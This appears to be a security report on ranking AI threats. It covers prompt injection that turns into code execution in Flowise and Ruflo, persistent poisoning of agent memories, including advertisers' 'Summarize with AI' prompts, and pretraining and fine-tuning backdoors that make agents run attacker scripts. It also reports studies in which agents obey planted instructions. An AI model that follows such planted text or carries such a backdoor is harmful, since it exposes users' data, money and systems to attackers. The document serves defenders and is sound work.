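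BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) gives the initiative's score as 9.8, with low attack complexity. GitHub, which supplied the score in NVD's entry, gave the flaw 9.5 and rated the complexity high, perhaps because a model does not always write what the attacker wants. Wiz's *CVE-2026-70477*, which the security company labels as AI-generated, notes that an attacker might need several attempts. The two scores differ by only 0.3 points even though the assessors disagreed about how hard the attack is, so neither score is much use for estimating the chance of success.

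GitHub's score also assumes serious damage to other systems that Flowise can reach. That is plausible if the account holds database passwords and model provider keys, which Wiz lists among the things at risk, but wrong for a test server with invented data and no keys. Wiz found no confirmed attacks using the flaw, although a working demonstration was public.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026), dated 21 April, describes an earlier prompt injection that led to code execution in the CSV Agent. The Zero Day Initiative reported the new flaw to Flowise two days later. Wiz lists at least eight ways past the filter and says that Flowise's developers eventually removed the component. This suggests that a list of forbidden patterns is a weak defence against programs written by a model, because an attacker needs only one phrasing that the list missed, and the model can help to write it.

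Coding agents routinely run what a model writes. In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated that prompt injection could let an attacker run code on the machine of someone using Claude Code or Codex to check untrusted software. The agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers other flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their consequences included code execution and stolen credentials, and all three companies released mitigations. The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI scored 10.0 on CVSS, the highest possible score.

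The AI Now Institute recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code. It doubts that human approval solves the problem, because people under time pressure get tired of prompts and stop checking them. The institute believes developers cannot fix the weakness in the model itself, since current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

If that is right, defenders should assume that some injections will succeed and concentrate on limiting what the resulting code can reach. An agent that reviews outside code can work in a disposable sandbox with a copy of the code and no keys. An agent that also has to publish software or change cloud settings is harder to protect because it needs real credentials.

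### Grading prompt injection as code execution

An attacker could use an injection to make the model write a hostile program, which Flowise then ran. Because Flowise ran the program, GitHub scored the flaw above 9 and filed it under code injection, the standard category for flaws that let an attacker supply code. If Flowise had only shown the program on the screen, the same injection would have been unrated under Microsoft's AI bug bar.

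A threat modeller should grade prompt injection as code execution wherever software executes a model's output. The grade should depend on where the output runs, so code in a sealed sandbox gets a lower grade than code on an application server. Code execution includes database queries as well as shell commands and Python. If software runs a model's queries unchecked, the attacker may be able to do whatever the database account allows.

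The expected-loss formula treats the chain from injection to code execution as one entry, using the injection's chance of success and the loss the executed code would cause.

This also weakens the argument that code execution includes the other outcomes. In Flowise, the attacker manipulated the output to run code. Code execution and output manipulation could each lead to the other, so asking which includes the other does not help rank them.

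### Questions to ask before accepting a "critical" label

A report of code execution often arrives with a high score and a screenshot of a command that worked. The screenshot shows that the code ran. A reviewer needs to establish four other things:

- Whose permissions does the code have? The name of the account is a poor guide. Root in Copilot's sandbox was worth less than an ordinary service account on a Flowise server with database passwords.
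- Which network can the code reach? The reviewer should test this from inside the environment, including connections to internal databases and to the internet. Praetorian's testers needed only a connection that nobody had blocked.
- Which secrets can it read? These include keys in files, in the server's settings and in anything the operator passes to a sandbox. The reviewer should also find out what each key permits.
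- Did the attacker breach the sandbox? If the code stayed inside, the severity depends on what was in there. The reviewer should also confirm that the sandbox was switched on in the deployed system.

Depending on the answers, code execution can rank at the top or the bottom of the retailer's list. In the earlier invented figures, code execution on the server cost $600,000 per success and had a 1% chance of happening each year. If the retailer now gives its assistant a shell on that server, an attacker needs only a successful prompt injection. If that raises the chance to 10%, the expected loss becomes $60,000 a year, four times the figure for the false returns policy.

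The retailer could instead put the shell in a sandbox with no keys or network access. Suppose attackers still have a 50% chance of running code there in a given year, but each success costs only $2,100 in disruption and cleanup. The expected loss is then $1,050, which is less than the $3,150 for the refund trick.

That figure is correct only if the sandbox never fails. If 1 in 100 successful attackers broke out onto the server, the average cost of a success would rise to about $8,080 and the expected yearly loss to about $4,040, roughly three-quarters of it from breakouts. At 5 in 100, the expected loss would be about $16,000, and code execution would again rank above the false policy, at $15,000. Once the retailer has removed everything valuable from the sandbox, the chance of a breakout affects the ranking more than the chance that an attacker runs code inside it.

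## Judging persistence

Persistence causes loss by making other harms last longer, so a threat modeller can judge it by how long it takes to evict the attacker and the cost of clean-up. These are t and c in the expected-loss formula.

The time to eviction includes the period before anyone notices the attack, and the cost of clean-up includes checking that the attacker has gone. Deleting a false memory from an assistant takes seconds, but the defender also has to look for other false memories and for anything the attacker left elsewhere. If each clean-up has a one in three chance of missing something, the defender will need one and a half clean-ups on average. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the attempts are independent, and a search that missed a foothold once may well miss it again.

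### Persistence in NVIDIA's kill chain

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages. In the recon stage, the attacker learns how the application works, including what kinds of memory it has. In the poison stage, they put hostile input where the model will process it, and in the hijack stage, the model acts on that input. In the persist stage, the attacker gets the input stored so that it can work again later. In the impact stage, the model's output triggers an action outside the model, such as a payment. NVIDIA's "poison" stage is broader than data poisoning because it includes prompt injections typed into a chat.

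For agents, NVIDIA adds a loop called iterate/pivot. An attacker who has hijacked an agent can use it to poison more data sources, rewrite its goals or make it fetch new instructions each time it runs. Fetching new instructions lets the attacker change the attack later without breaking in again.

NVIDIA lists four places where an injection can persist: the current session's history, memory that lasts across sessions, a resource that several users share, and an agent's plan. In its worked example of a shared resource, an attacker writes a forum post, the application copies the post into its retrieval store, and the post can then affect any user who asks about the same subject. NVIDIA calls persistence "automatic" here because the attacker does nothing extra to get it. A defender who estimates the chance of a successful injection into such a store should assume that the injection will also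 persist.

The four paths leave out the model's weights, an agent's configuration files and the machine the agent runs on. An attacker who reaches any of these may be harder to remove.

### Six places where influence can survive

The table lists places roughly from easiest to hardest to clear. An agent's plan has no row of its own because it is normally stored in the session or in a file.

| Place | What removes the influence | Evidence that it has gone |
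|---|---|---|
| Session history | A new session | The same request gets a normal answer in a new session |
| An assistant's long-term memory | Deleting the entry or wiping the memory | The user recognises every remaining entry, and new sessions behave normally |
| A shared retrieval store | Restoring the documents from a copy older than the attack and rebuilding the search index | Every document matches a trusted copy, and searches no longer return the planted text |
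| An agent's configuration files | Restoring reviewed versions on every machine that has them | The files match the reviewed versions, and still match after the agent has run |
| A foothold on the host | Rebuilding the machine from a clean image and replacing every key it held | The old keys no longer work, and the new machine makes no unexplained connections |
| The weights | Loading a clean copy or, if there is none, retraining on checked data | The file matches a copy made before the attack; after retraining, only tests, which can miss an unknown trigger |

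Starting a new session reliably stops the attack only if the software has not already copied the planted text into memory. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of memory by planting an instruction in an agent's memory, erasing the conversation history and giving the agent a harmless task. If the agent still chose the wrong tool, the memory had to be the cause. Agents with no planted instruction never chose the wrong tool. A defender can run the same test after an incident.

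Telling an agent to stop is less effective than deleting the poisoned memory. When Xu and colleagues corrected their agents in words but left the planted entry in place, the agents relapsed in every trial. Deletion is easy if one person owns the memory and can read it, but harder if agents share memories. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a researcher at Cisco, describes an attack on Claude Code in which one poisoned memory could spread to other sessions, users and subordinate agents. He recommends recording where each memory came from and giving it an expiry date. An expiry date limits how long a poisoned memory lasts even if nobody notices the attack, unless the agent copies the text into a newer entry first.

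To clean a shared store, the defender has to know what changed and when. A company that records the source of every document can remove everything that came from one source. Otherwise it has to restore the whole store from a backup and lose the genuine documents added since. The backup has to be older than the attack, so 30 days of backups don't help against a document that went unnoticed for 60 days.

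Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes an open-source tool from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The tool takes snapshots of an agent's memory, so that an operator can restore an earlier state, and computes hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the data does. A mismatched hash shows that somebody altered an entry that should have stayed fixed, but the check can't detect tampering that happened before the first hash was computed.

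The tool also screens text before it enters the memory. In the project's own benchmark, it caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples. The test was small, the rules are public, and the project has not yet tested the tool against attackers who adapt to them. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memories, found that existing defences of this kind become much less effective when the attack goes beyond directly corrupting an entry. Screening therefore lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, but passing it is weak evidence that a memory is clean.

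Configuration files rank as harder to clear than a retrieval store, even though each file is small and easy to restore, because the agent treats them as orders from its owner and because copies travel with projects between developers' machines. An agent that can edit its own files may also put the planted text back. In the Cisco attack, the attacker influenced both the agent's memory and other trusted instructions. *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*, a personal blog post by jcmunera, reports that this influence lasted across every project, session and reboot until Anthropic fixed the flaw. A defender would have to stop the agent and restore its files and memory together, since either could reinfect the other.

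An attacker with full control of a host can alter the logs and tools that a defender would use to detect the intrusion. This is why defenders usually rebuild a compromised machine instead of cleaning it. Rebuilding does not revoke keys the attacker has copied, so the defender has to replace those separately.

Altered weights can be quick to fix. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's agent software that researchers used to reach Ollama, a program for running models, and persistently poison a model's behaviour. An affected operator needs to install the patch and replace the model, but can probably download a clean copy. Weights come last in the table because a backdoor planted during training leaves no clean copy of the finished model to restore.

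The order can change with the system. A retrieval store with a million documents and no backups may be harder to clean than a server that the operator rebuilds every night, and wiping the memories of 10,000 users takes more work than restoring one configuration file.

### Ruflo and the memory that a patch leaves behind

Ruflo is open-source software for running groups of agents built on Claude Code and Codex. Until version 3.16.3, its default installation had a control interface that accepted commands from the network without a password. According to The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026), the interface gave access to 233 tools, including a shell and the agents' memory.

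CVE-2026-59726, a flaw in Ruflo, has a CVSS score of 10.0. GitHub assigned the score, as NIST's *CVE-2026-59726 Detail* (2026) has no assessment of its own. An attacker could run code, read Ruflo's keys for model providers, and write to AgentDB, which stores patterns that Ruflo's agents learn from. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* reports that poisoned patterns could change the output for all users.

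The security company Noma Security found the flaw and reported it on 30 June 2026. Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, released a fix within 24 hours. The official CVE record, MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. The note dates from 9 July, the day the record came out, so it doesn't cover the weeks that followed.

The fix closes the interface but does not undo what an attacker did before the operator installed it. The attacker might have left a hostile program in the application's directory, copied the keys and planted patterns in AgentDB. Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability in Widely Adopted Open Source AI Agent* (2026) advises rebuilding the containers from a clean image, replacing the keys and auditing the memory. Noma sells monitoring for agents, so it has a reason to stress the memory, but Cohen's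 release notes also state that an attacker could leave a poisoned pattern that steers later outputs.

For an ordinary server, only the first two steps would be standard. *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface*, by the security testing company Synack, lists the usual response to code execution as isolating the system, patching it, replacing exposed keys, investigating the host and rebuilding where necessary. A team that did all of this to Ruflo would remove the hostile program and make the stolen keys useless. But it might then reconnect the old AgentDB store to the new machine to keep what the agents have learned, which would restore the attacker's influence.

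The host foothold is lower in the table than the memory, but here the memory could easily outlast it. How long each one lasts depends on how hard it is to remove and whether anyone looks for it, and security teams have long practice in looking for hostile programs.

If agents wrote most of the patterns in the store themselves, an audit may not identify the fake ones, because no employee can say which are genuine. A snapshot helps only if it predates the exposure, and the flaw affected every version before 3.16.3. An operator who had used the default settings from the start, on a machine that outsiders could reach, may have no such snapshot. The surest remedy is then to wipe the store, so the lost learning counts as part of the damage. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the wipe was necessary, since an attacker could clear the shell's history to remove traces, according to SecurityWeek.

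None of this affects the CVSS score. Code execution with no password and full damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability was probably enough for a 10.0 by itself, so Ruflo would have scored about the same without a memory. A threat modeller who starts from the score has to account separately for the extra time it takes to evict the attacker and the extra clean-up.

### Companies that plant recommendations

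The Ruflo attacker needed control of the machine to write to the memory, but advertisers have tried to write to AI assistants' memories with a link. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant promotional memories. They came from 31 real businesses, one of them a security vendor, in 14 industries that included health, finance and legal services.

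The prompts were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. This contained an instruction to summarize the page and another to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Website owners can add such buttons with free tools, which their makers market as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

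Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures do not show how many assistants stored anything. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the attacks reported earlier against its own Copilot. The attempts by 31 companies are still good evidence of what attackers prefer. The companies sought only persistence, not code execution or stolen data, because an attempt costs almost nothing and a stored memory can bias every later answer on the subject.

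The published scales give this sort of attack little weight. Google pays at most $5,000 for context manipulation, and under Microsoft's bug bar a biased recommendation would probably count as a content issue and go unrated. That seems right for a single question about invoicing software. But in Microsoft's own hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog and, weeks later, signs a contract worth millions on an assistant's advice. The loss depends on which decisions people make with the assistant, and a planted memory can persist until they make an expensive one.

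Microsoft suggests that security teams search their records for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt. Its sample searches cover a week, and the raw data goes back at most 30 days. A memory can last much longer, so an empty search result does not show that employees' assistants are free of planted memories. To check that, somebody has to read the list of saved memories.

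### When the model ignores the planted text

Planted text is arguably a weaker form of persistence than a hostile program installed on a host. The program runs whenever the machine starts, but the text has no effect unless a model reads and follows it.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) breaks the attack into three steps: the assistant has to store a false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. The chances of success at each step multiply, so an attack that succeeds nine times in ten at each step works 73% of the time overall, and one that succeeds half the time at each step works 12.5%.

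The results vary widely between models. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then asked assistants to process them. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories (7.5%) designed to change what an agent does, so the objection largely holds for this route when an assistant is built on that model. In tests where a separate program managed the memory, all three steps succeeded in 41% to 74% of the conversations and in up to 66% of one set of agent tasks.

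Xu and colleagues report higher figures. Agents followed a planted instruction to prefer a risky tool in at least 97% of trials once it was in their memory, and it still worked after more than 30 rounds of other tasks. Instructions to carry out steps in the wrong order worked in only 53% to 69% of trials. But the researchers planted their text through ordinary messages to the agent, which an agent has more reason to trust than a web page. They also used models from 2025, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may resist these instructions better.

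The objection is strongest when the requested action is conspicuous, the memory belongs to one user and a person approves the agent's actions. It is weaker for a shared store, where a planted document that the model obeys in only 1% of conversations still produces 100 bad outcomes in 10,000 conversations. It hardly applies to a false returns policy, which contains no instruction for the model to refuse. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of memory poisoning in agents, found that defences against prompt injection cover such attacks incompletely. It also found that systems which store and retrieve memories more aggressively do better on long tasks but are more exposed, so a developer cannot limit memory use without losing some of its benefit.

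An attacker who already has access to the store, as in Ruflo, can skip the step that Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly resisted. If an agent has a shell, the planted text may need to work only once, because the attacker can then install a hostile program on the host.

In the expected-loss formula, the daily loss, d, is lower when the model often ignores planted text. If the model follows the text one time in ten, d is about a tenth of what it would be if the model always did. The cost of finding the text stays the same, and so does the time to eviction, because the text remains in the store until somebody removes it. The defender still has to remove text that the current model ignores, because the next model to read it may follow it.

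## Judging data poisoning

An attacker can poison four kinds of data, and they differ so much that data poisoning should not have a single place in a ranking. The first is pretraining data, a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, that a language model learns to predict in the first and longest stage of training. The second is fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of examples used to adapt the model afterwards. The third is data from users, on which some companies continuously retrain a model. The fourth is documents in a retrieval store, which change the model's answers without training it.

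Suppose the retailer depends on all four. It rents a language model that another company pretrained and fine-tunes it on old support tickets. It updates its fraud filter every week with recent refund claims and keeps its returns policies in a retrieval store.

### Four targets compared

The entries in this table are judgements about typical cases.

| Target | Access needed | Delay before effect | Attacker's control over the result | Chance of detection | Cost of repair |
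|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Publishing text on the web | Months or years, until a developer trains and releases a model | Low | Low | Very high: often a new model |
| Fine-tuning data | Supplying or editing training examples | Days to months, until the next fine-tuning | High if the examples get in | Moderate: people can review a small dataset | Moderate: checking the examples and fine-tuning a clean model again |
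| Data for continuous retraining | Often just a user account | Hours to weeks, until the next update | Moderate: later data may dilute the poison | Moderate: the operator can compare versions | Low if a clean earlier version exists |
| Retrieval store | Adding a document, or publishing a page that the system's search will find | Minutes to days | High: the model reads the attacker's exact words | High once someone questions an answer | Low: deleting the document and looking for others |

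Poisoning a retrieval store gives the attacker the most control because the planted text reaches the model word for word. It is also the easiest kind of poisoning to trace. If the assistant quotes a false returns policy, an employee can search the store for it. A backdoor from pretraining is harder to trace because the retailer has no access to the documents that caused it, which may be hidden among billions of others.

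Continuous retraining gives ordinary customers a way to poison the filter. A fraudster could file many small claims that look honest, so that the filter learns to accept a certain type of claim. The retailer can test each week's filter on a fixed set of known frauds and go back to last week's version if the new one misses more. This works less well against slow poisoning, because every recent version may be slightly worse than the one before and none may be clean.

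Access to fine-tuning data varies most. Some companies let only a few employees edit the examples, while others buy them from contractors or, like the retailer, take them from customers' messages.

### The 250-document experiment

In earlier studies of pretraining, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. This implied that larger models were harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead, and reported the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

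The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

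Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

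Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one and was no better protected, so a developer can't count on a large dataset to dilute the effect of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models, notes that tens of poisoned examples were often enough in earlier work. An attacker who can get a small number of poisoned examples into a fine-tuning dataset can therefore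 plant a harmful backdoor.

People sometimes read too much about pretraining into the figure of 250. It comes from the gibberish test, which Anthropic describes as involving "low-stakes behaviors". The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Training the German-switching models on more clean text weakened their backdoor. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get them there.

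### Harmful backdoors and real training sets

Two papers from 2026 address these gaps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful backdoor in an agent. Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both this paper and the 250-document study, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

The researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, which is remote code execution. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. A prompt counted as a success if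 the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on a single attempt is lower.

This took far more poison than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues equate 2,500 documents with 0.0005% of the data, so 0.1% would be about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for a matching model at the full dose. The researchers trained one model at each lower dose and did not test the file path, which might have worked better, at those doses. Their results show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean post-training, but the evidence that 250 documents are enough still comes from a backdoor that makes models output gibberish.

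The results also suggest that buyers will struggle to detect such a backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what it can reach. These measures also protect against prompt injection, and they work even if the defender doesn't know the trigger.

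In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on public web pages would end up in training data. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments remained after the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that remove poor or non-English text. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

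At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would need to try about 190,000 pages. But most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy to automate.

The true number is probably higher. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, some of which block automated comments, and tested the filters of only one open dataset. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain roughly 3% as much poisoned text. Developers can also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

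Poisoning the training data doesn't guarantee an effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data cut that gap from 19 percentage points to less than 3, and larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

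Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with success rising from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. The form of the poison may explain some of the disagreement. Graf and colleagues planted questions and answers. When Hu and colleagues planted sample conversations instead of ordinary prose, their success rate with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. The attacks also had different aims, and a hidden trigger may be harder for clean training to overwrite than a general preference. Until someone resolves the disagreement, developers should not rely on fine-tuning to remove poison.

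### The Pravda network

The most widely discussed real-world case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false stories the network had spread (15 of them, according to The Decoder). Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. They say the network set out to influence chatbots.

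Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times in two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 8%, and most of those answers warned that the claim was unverified or linked to disinformation.

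Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. Nearly all of them came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers argue that if the network had corrupted the chatbots more generally, its sites should also have appeared in answers to broad questions.

The 33% and 5% figures measure different things, because the two teams used different prompts and only partly overlapping sets of chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. Results in their own study, which they call preliminary, varied widely between chatbots, and Gemini 2.5 Flash supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers. Ordinary users probably see such claims much less often than either figure suggests,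 because few people ask such specific questions.

The two explanations can both be true. A propagandist could look for a subject with little coverage and fill the gap, and Lawfare describes disinformation that exploits such data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this could happen but doubt that Pravda does it, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western outlets have covered the subject. That is a fair argument about the network's method, but a defender has much the same work to do either way, which is to block known propaganda sites and make the system cautious when it finds only weak sources.

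Neither audit shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page probably found it with a search tool, and Sadeghi and Blachez refer to "retrieved data", so the dispute is mostly about retrieval.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks for evidence of poisoned training data. The lab, part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. It could not test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before most of them existed.

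DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda. It gave the model the opening of an article from the Russian broadcaster RT, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the lab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. An attacker who publishes large numbers of pages can't predict which ones a developer will keep for training, and may never find out.

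According to DFRLab, an operator can block a bad website at the retrieval stage, but only full retraining can fix poisoned weights. The claim about retraining is too strong as a general rule, since training on clean data weakened the German-switching backdoor. Still, a developer that doesn't know what the poison does can reasonably plan for full retraining.

A more recent study suggests that the retrieval problem has continued. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers at Demos, a British think tank, asked five models about 50 narratives from a different sanctioned Russian organisation. They judged that 16.6% of answers could serve the propaganda, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. Most of the remaining answers discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. The claims were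 lurid and far from mainstream news, so data voids could explain this result too. OpenAI objected that the study used a retired model that was available only to developers.

### The label "high-impact, low-frequency"

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) calls poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk. The taxonomy is meant to help companies put AI risks into financial terms, but it gives no figures for how often poisoning happens or how much companies lose to it.

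The closest thing to evidence is his review of 133 reports from May to November 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. He classes 81 as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and 7 as supply-chain incidents. That leaves 9 for the other six categories, including poisoning, so poisoning accounts for at most 7% of the incidents and possibly none.

This fits "low-frequency", but it is weak evidence, because people report harms they can see, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Huwyler similarly attributes the low counts for bias and for models that become less accurate over time to companies keeping internal failures private. He also classifies disinformation operations as misuse, so a campaign like Pravda's might not count as poisoning. The paper's account of its findings is also inconsistent. The methods section lists unreliable outputs and bias as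 the most common failures, while the results section ranks misuse first and describes the count for bias as low.

The review records no financial losses, so it doesn't support "high-impact". That half of the label depends on reasoning about how poisoning works, which holds only for some targets. The label fits pretraining best, since poisoned data there could reach every user of a model but is unlikely to. It fits retrieval stores worst, because a poisoned document can be easy to plant and is usually easy to remove.

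### Ranking poisoning high or low

A defender can argue for ranking poisoning high because one successful attack affects many people. A backdoor in a pretrained model reaches every company that builds on the model, and Microsoft's scale rates poisoning Critical when it affects other users. Standard tests are likely to miss the backdoor, so eviction may take months or years. Repair takes a lot of work because the developer has to find the bad data before safely retraining the model.

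Data poisoning could be ranked low because it is slow and uncertain. The English-language Pravda site has been growing since 2023, and in April 2026 DFRLab still could not say whether any model had learned from it. A criminal who wants money this month would choose another attack, but a government can wait, and publishing more articles costs it little.

A further argument, that anyone able to poison the data could do something more direct, is convincing when only employees can edit the training examples but fails when the data comes from outsiders. An attacker who has broken into the storage for employee-edited examples can often reach the finished model too, and could replace it with a file that runs hostile code when someone loads it. But a customer who files a misleading support ticket has no access to the retailer's servers, so poisoning may be the most they can achieve.

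The false returns policy is still the retailer's main poisoning risk, with an expected loss of $15,000 a year in the earlier invented figures. Suppose planted tickets have a 2% chance of creating a backdoor through fine-tuning. The backdoor would cost an average of $1,000 a day for 180 days, and the retailer would spend $60,000 checking its tickets and fine-tuning a clean model. A successful backdoor would therefore cost $240,000, compared with $150,000 for the false policy, but the expected yearly loss would be only $4,800.

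That order depends on someone reviewing the tickets before training. If the retailer trained on every closed ticket automatically and the chance rose to 10%, the expected loss would be $24,000 and the backdoor would rank above the false policy. The retailer can't review pretraining data this way. It can ask its supplier where the data came from, but its best protection is to limit what the assistant can do without approval, whatever the model has learned. A company that trains its own models has to rank the poisoning of pretraining data much higher.

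## Judging output manipulation

A wrong answer from a model does no damage until a person or a program acts on it, so output manipulation has no fixed severity. Suppose an attacker gets a retailer's assistant to say that a $900 coat costs $1. The retailer loses nothing if the assistant only repeats the price in the chat, but loses $899 if the checkout software accepts it. A threat modeller therefore has to check what people and programs do with the output.

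### From text to action

The table lists five things that can happen to an output, roughly from least to most severe. Outputs that software runs as code belong with remote code execution.

| What happens to the output | Who bears the harm | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attacker reads it | Usually nobody, unless it contains secrets or dangerous instructions | Keeping secrets out of the model's context and filtering dangerous content |
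| Another user reads it | The reader, if they believe it or follow its advice | Keeping the attacker's text out of other people's sessions, and showing sources |
| It decides something about a person | The person, or the organisation that relies on the decision | A second source of evidence, human review of costly cases, and a way to appeal |
| It triggers a tool call | Whoever owns the money, account or data that the tool can reach | Narrow permissions, spending caps, and approval outside the model |
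| It causes a physical action | Anyone nearby | Limits in the device that the model can't override |

Companies disagree about which outputs are harmless. Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, as a vulnerability. Google's earlier criteria, which Dark Reading reproduces, covered prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. A defender can avoid the question by never putting a password or key in the prompt.

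Low-severity attacks can still pose a high risk if they happen often. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors and researchers tend to focus on technical flaws, while most actual incidents involve content safety. A defender who leaves bad content out of the ranking because each case is minor may underestimate the total harm it does over a year.

When another user reads the output, the harm depends on what they do with it. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, describes a prank in which Reddit users faked excitement about "Glorbo", a character they had invented for the game World of Warcraft. A model that wrote news articles from Reddit threads then wrote one about Glorbo. This embarrassed the publisher but did readers little harm. A similar trick in a thread about medicine doses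 could injure someone.

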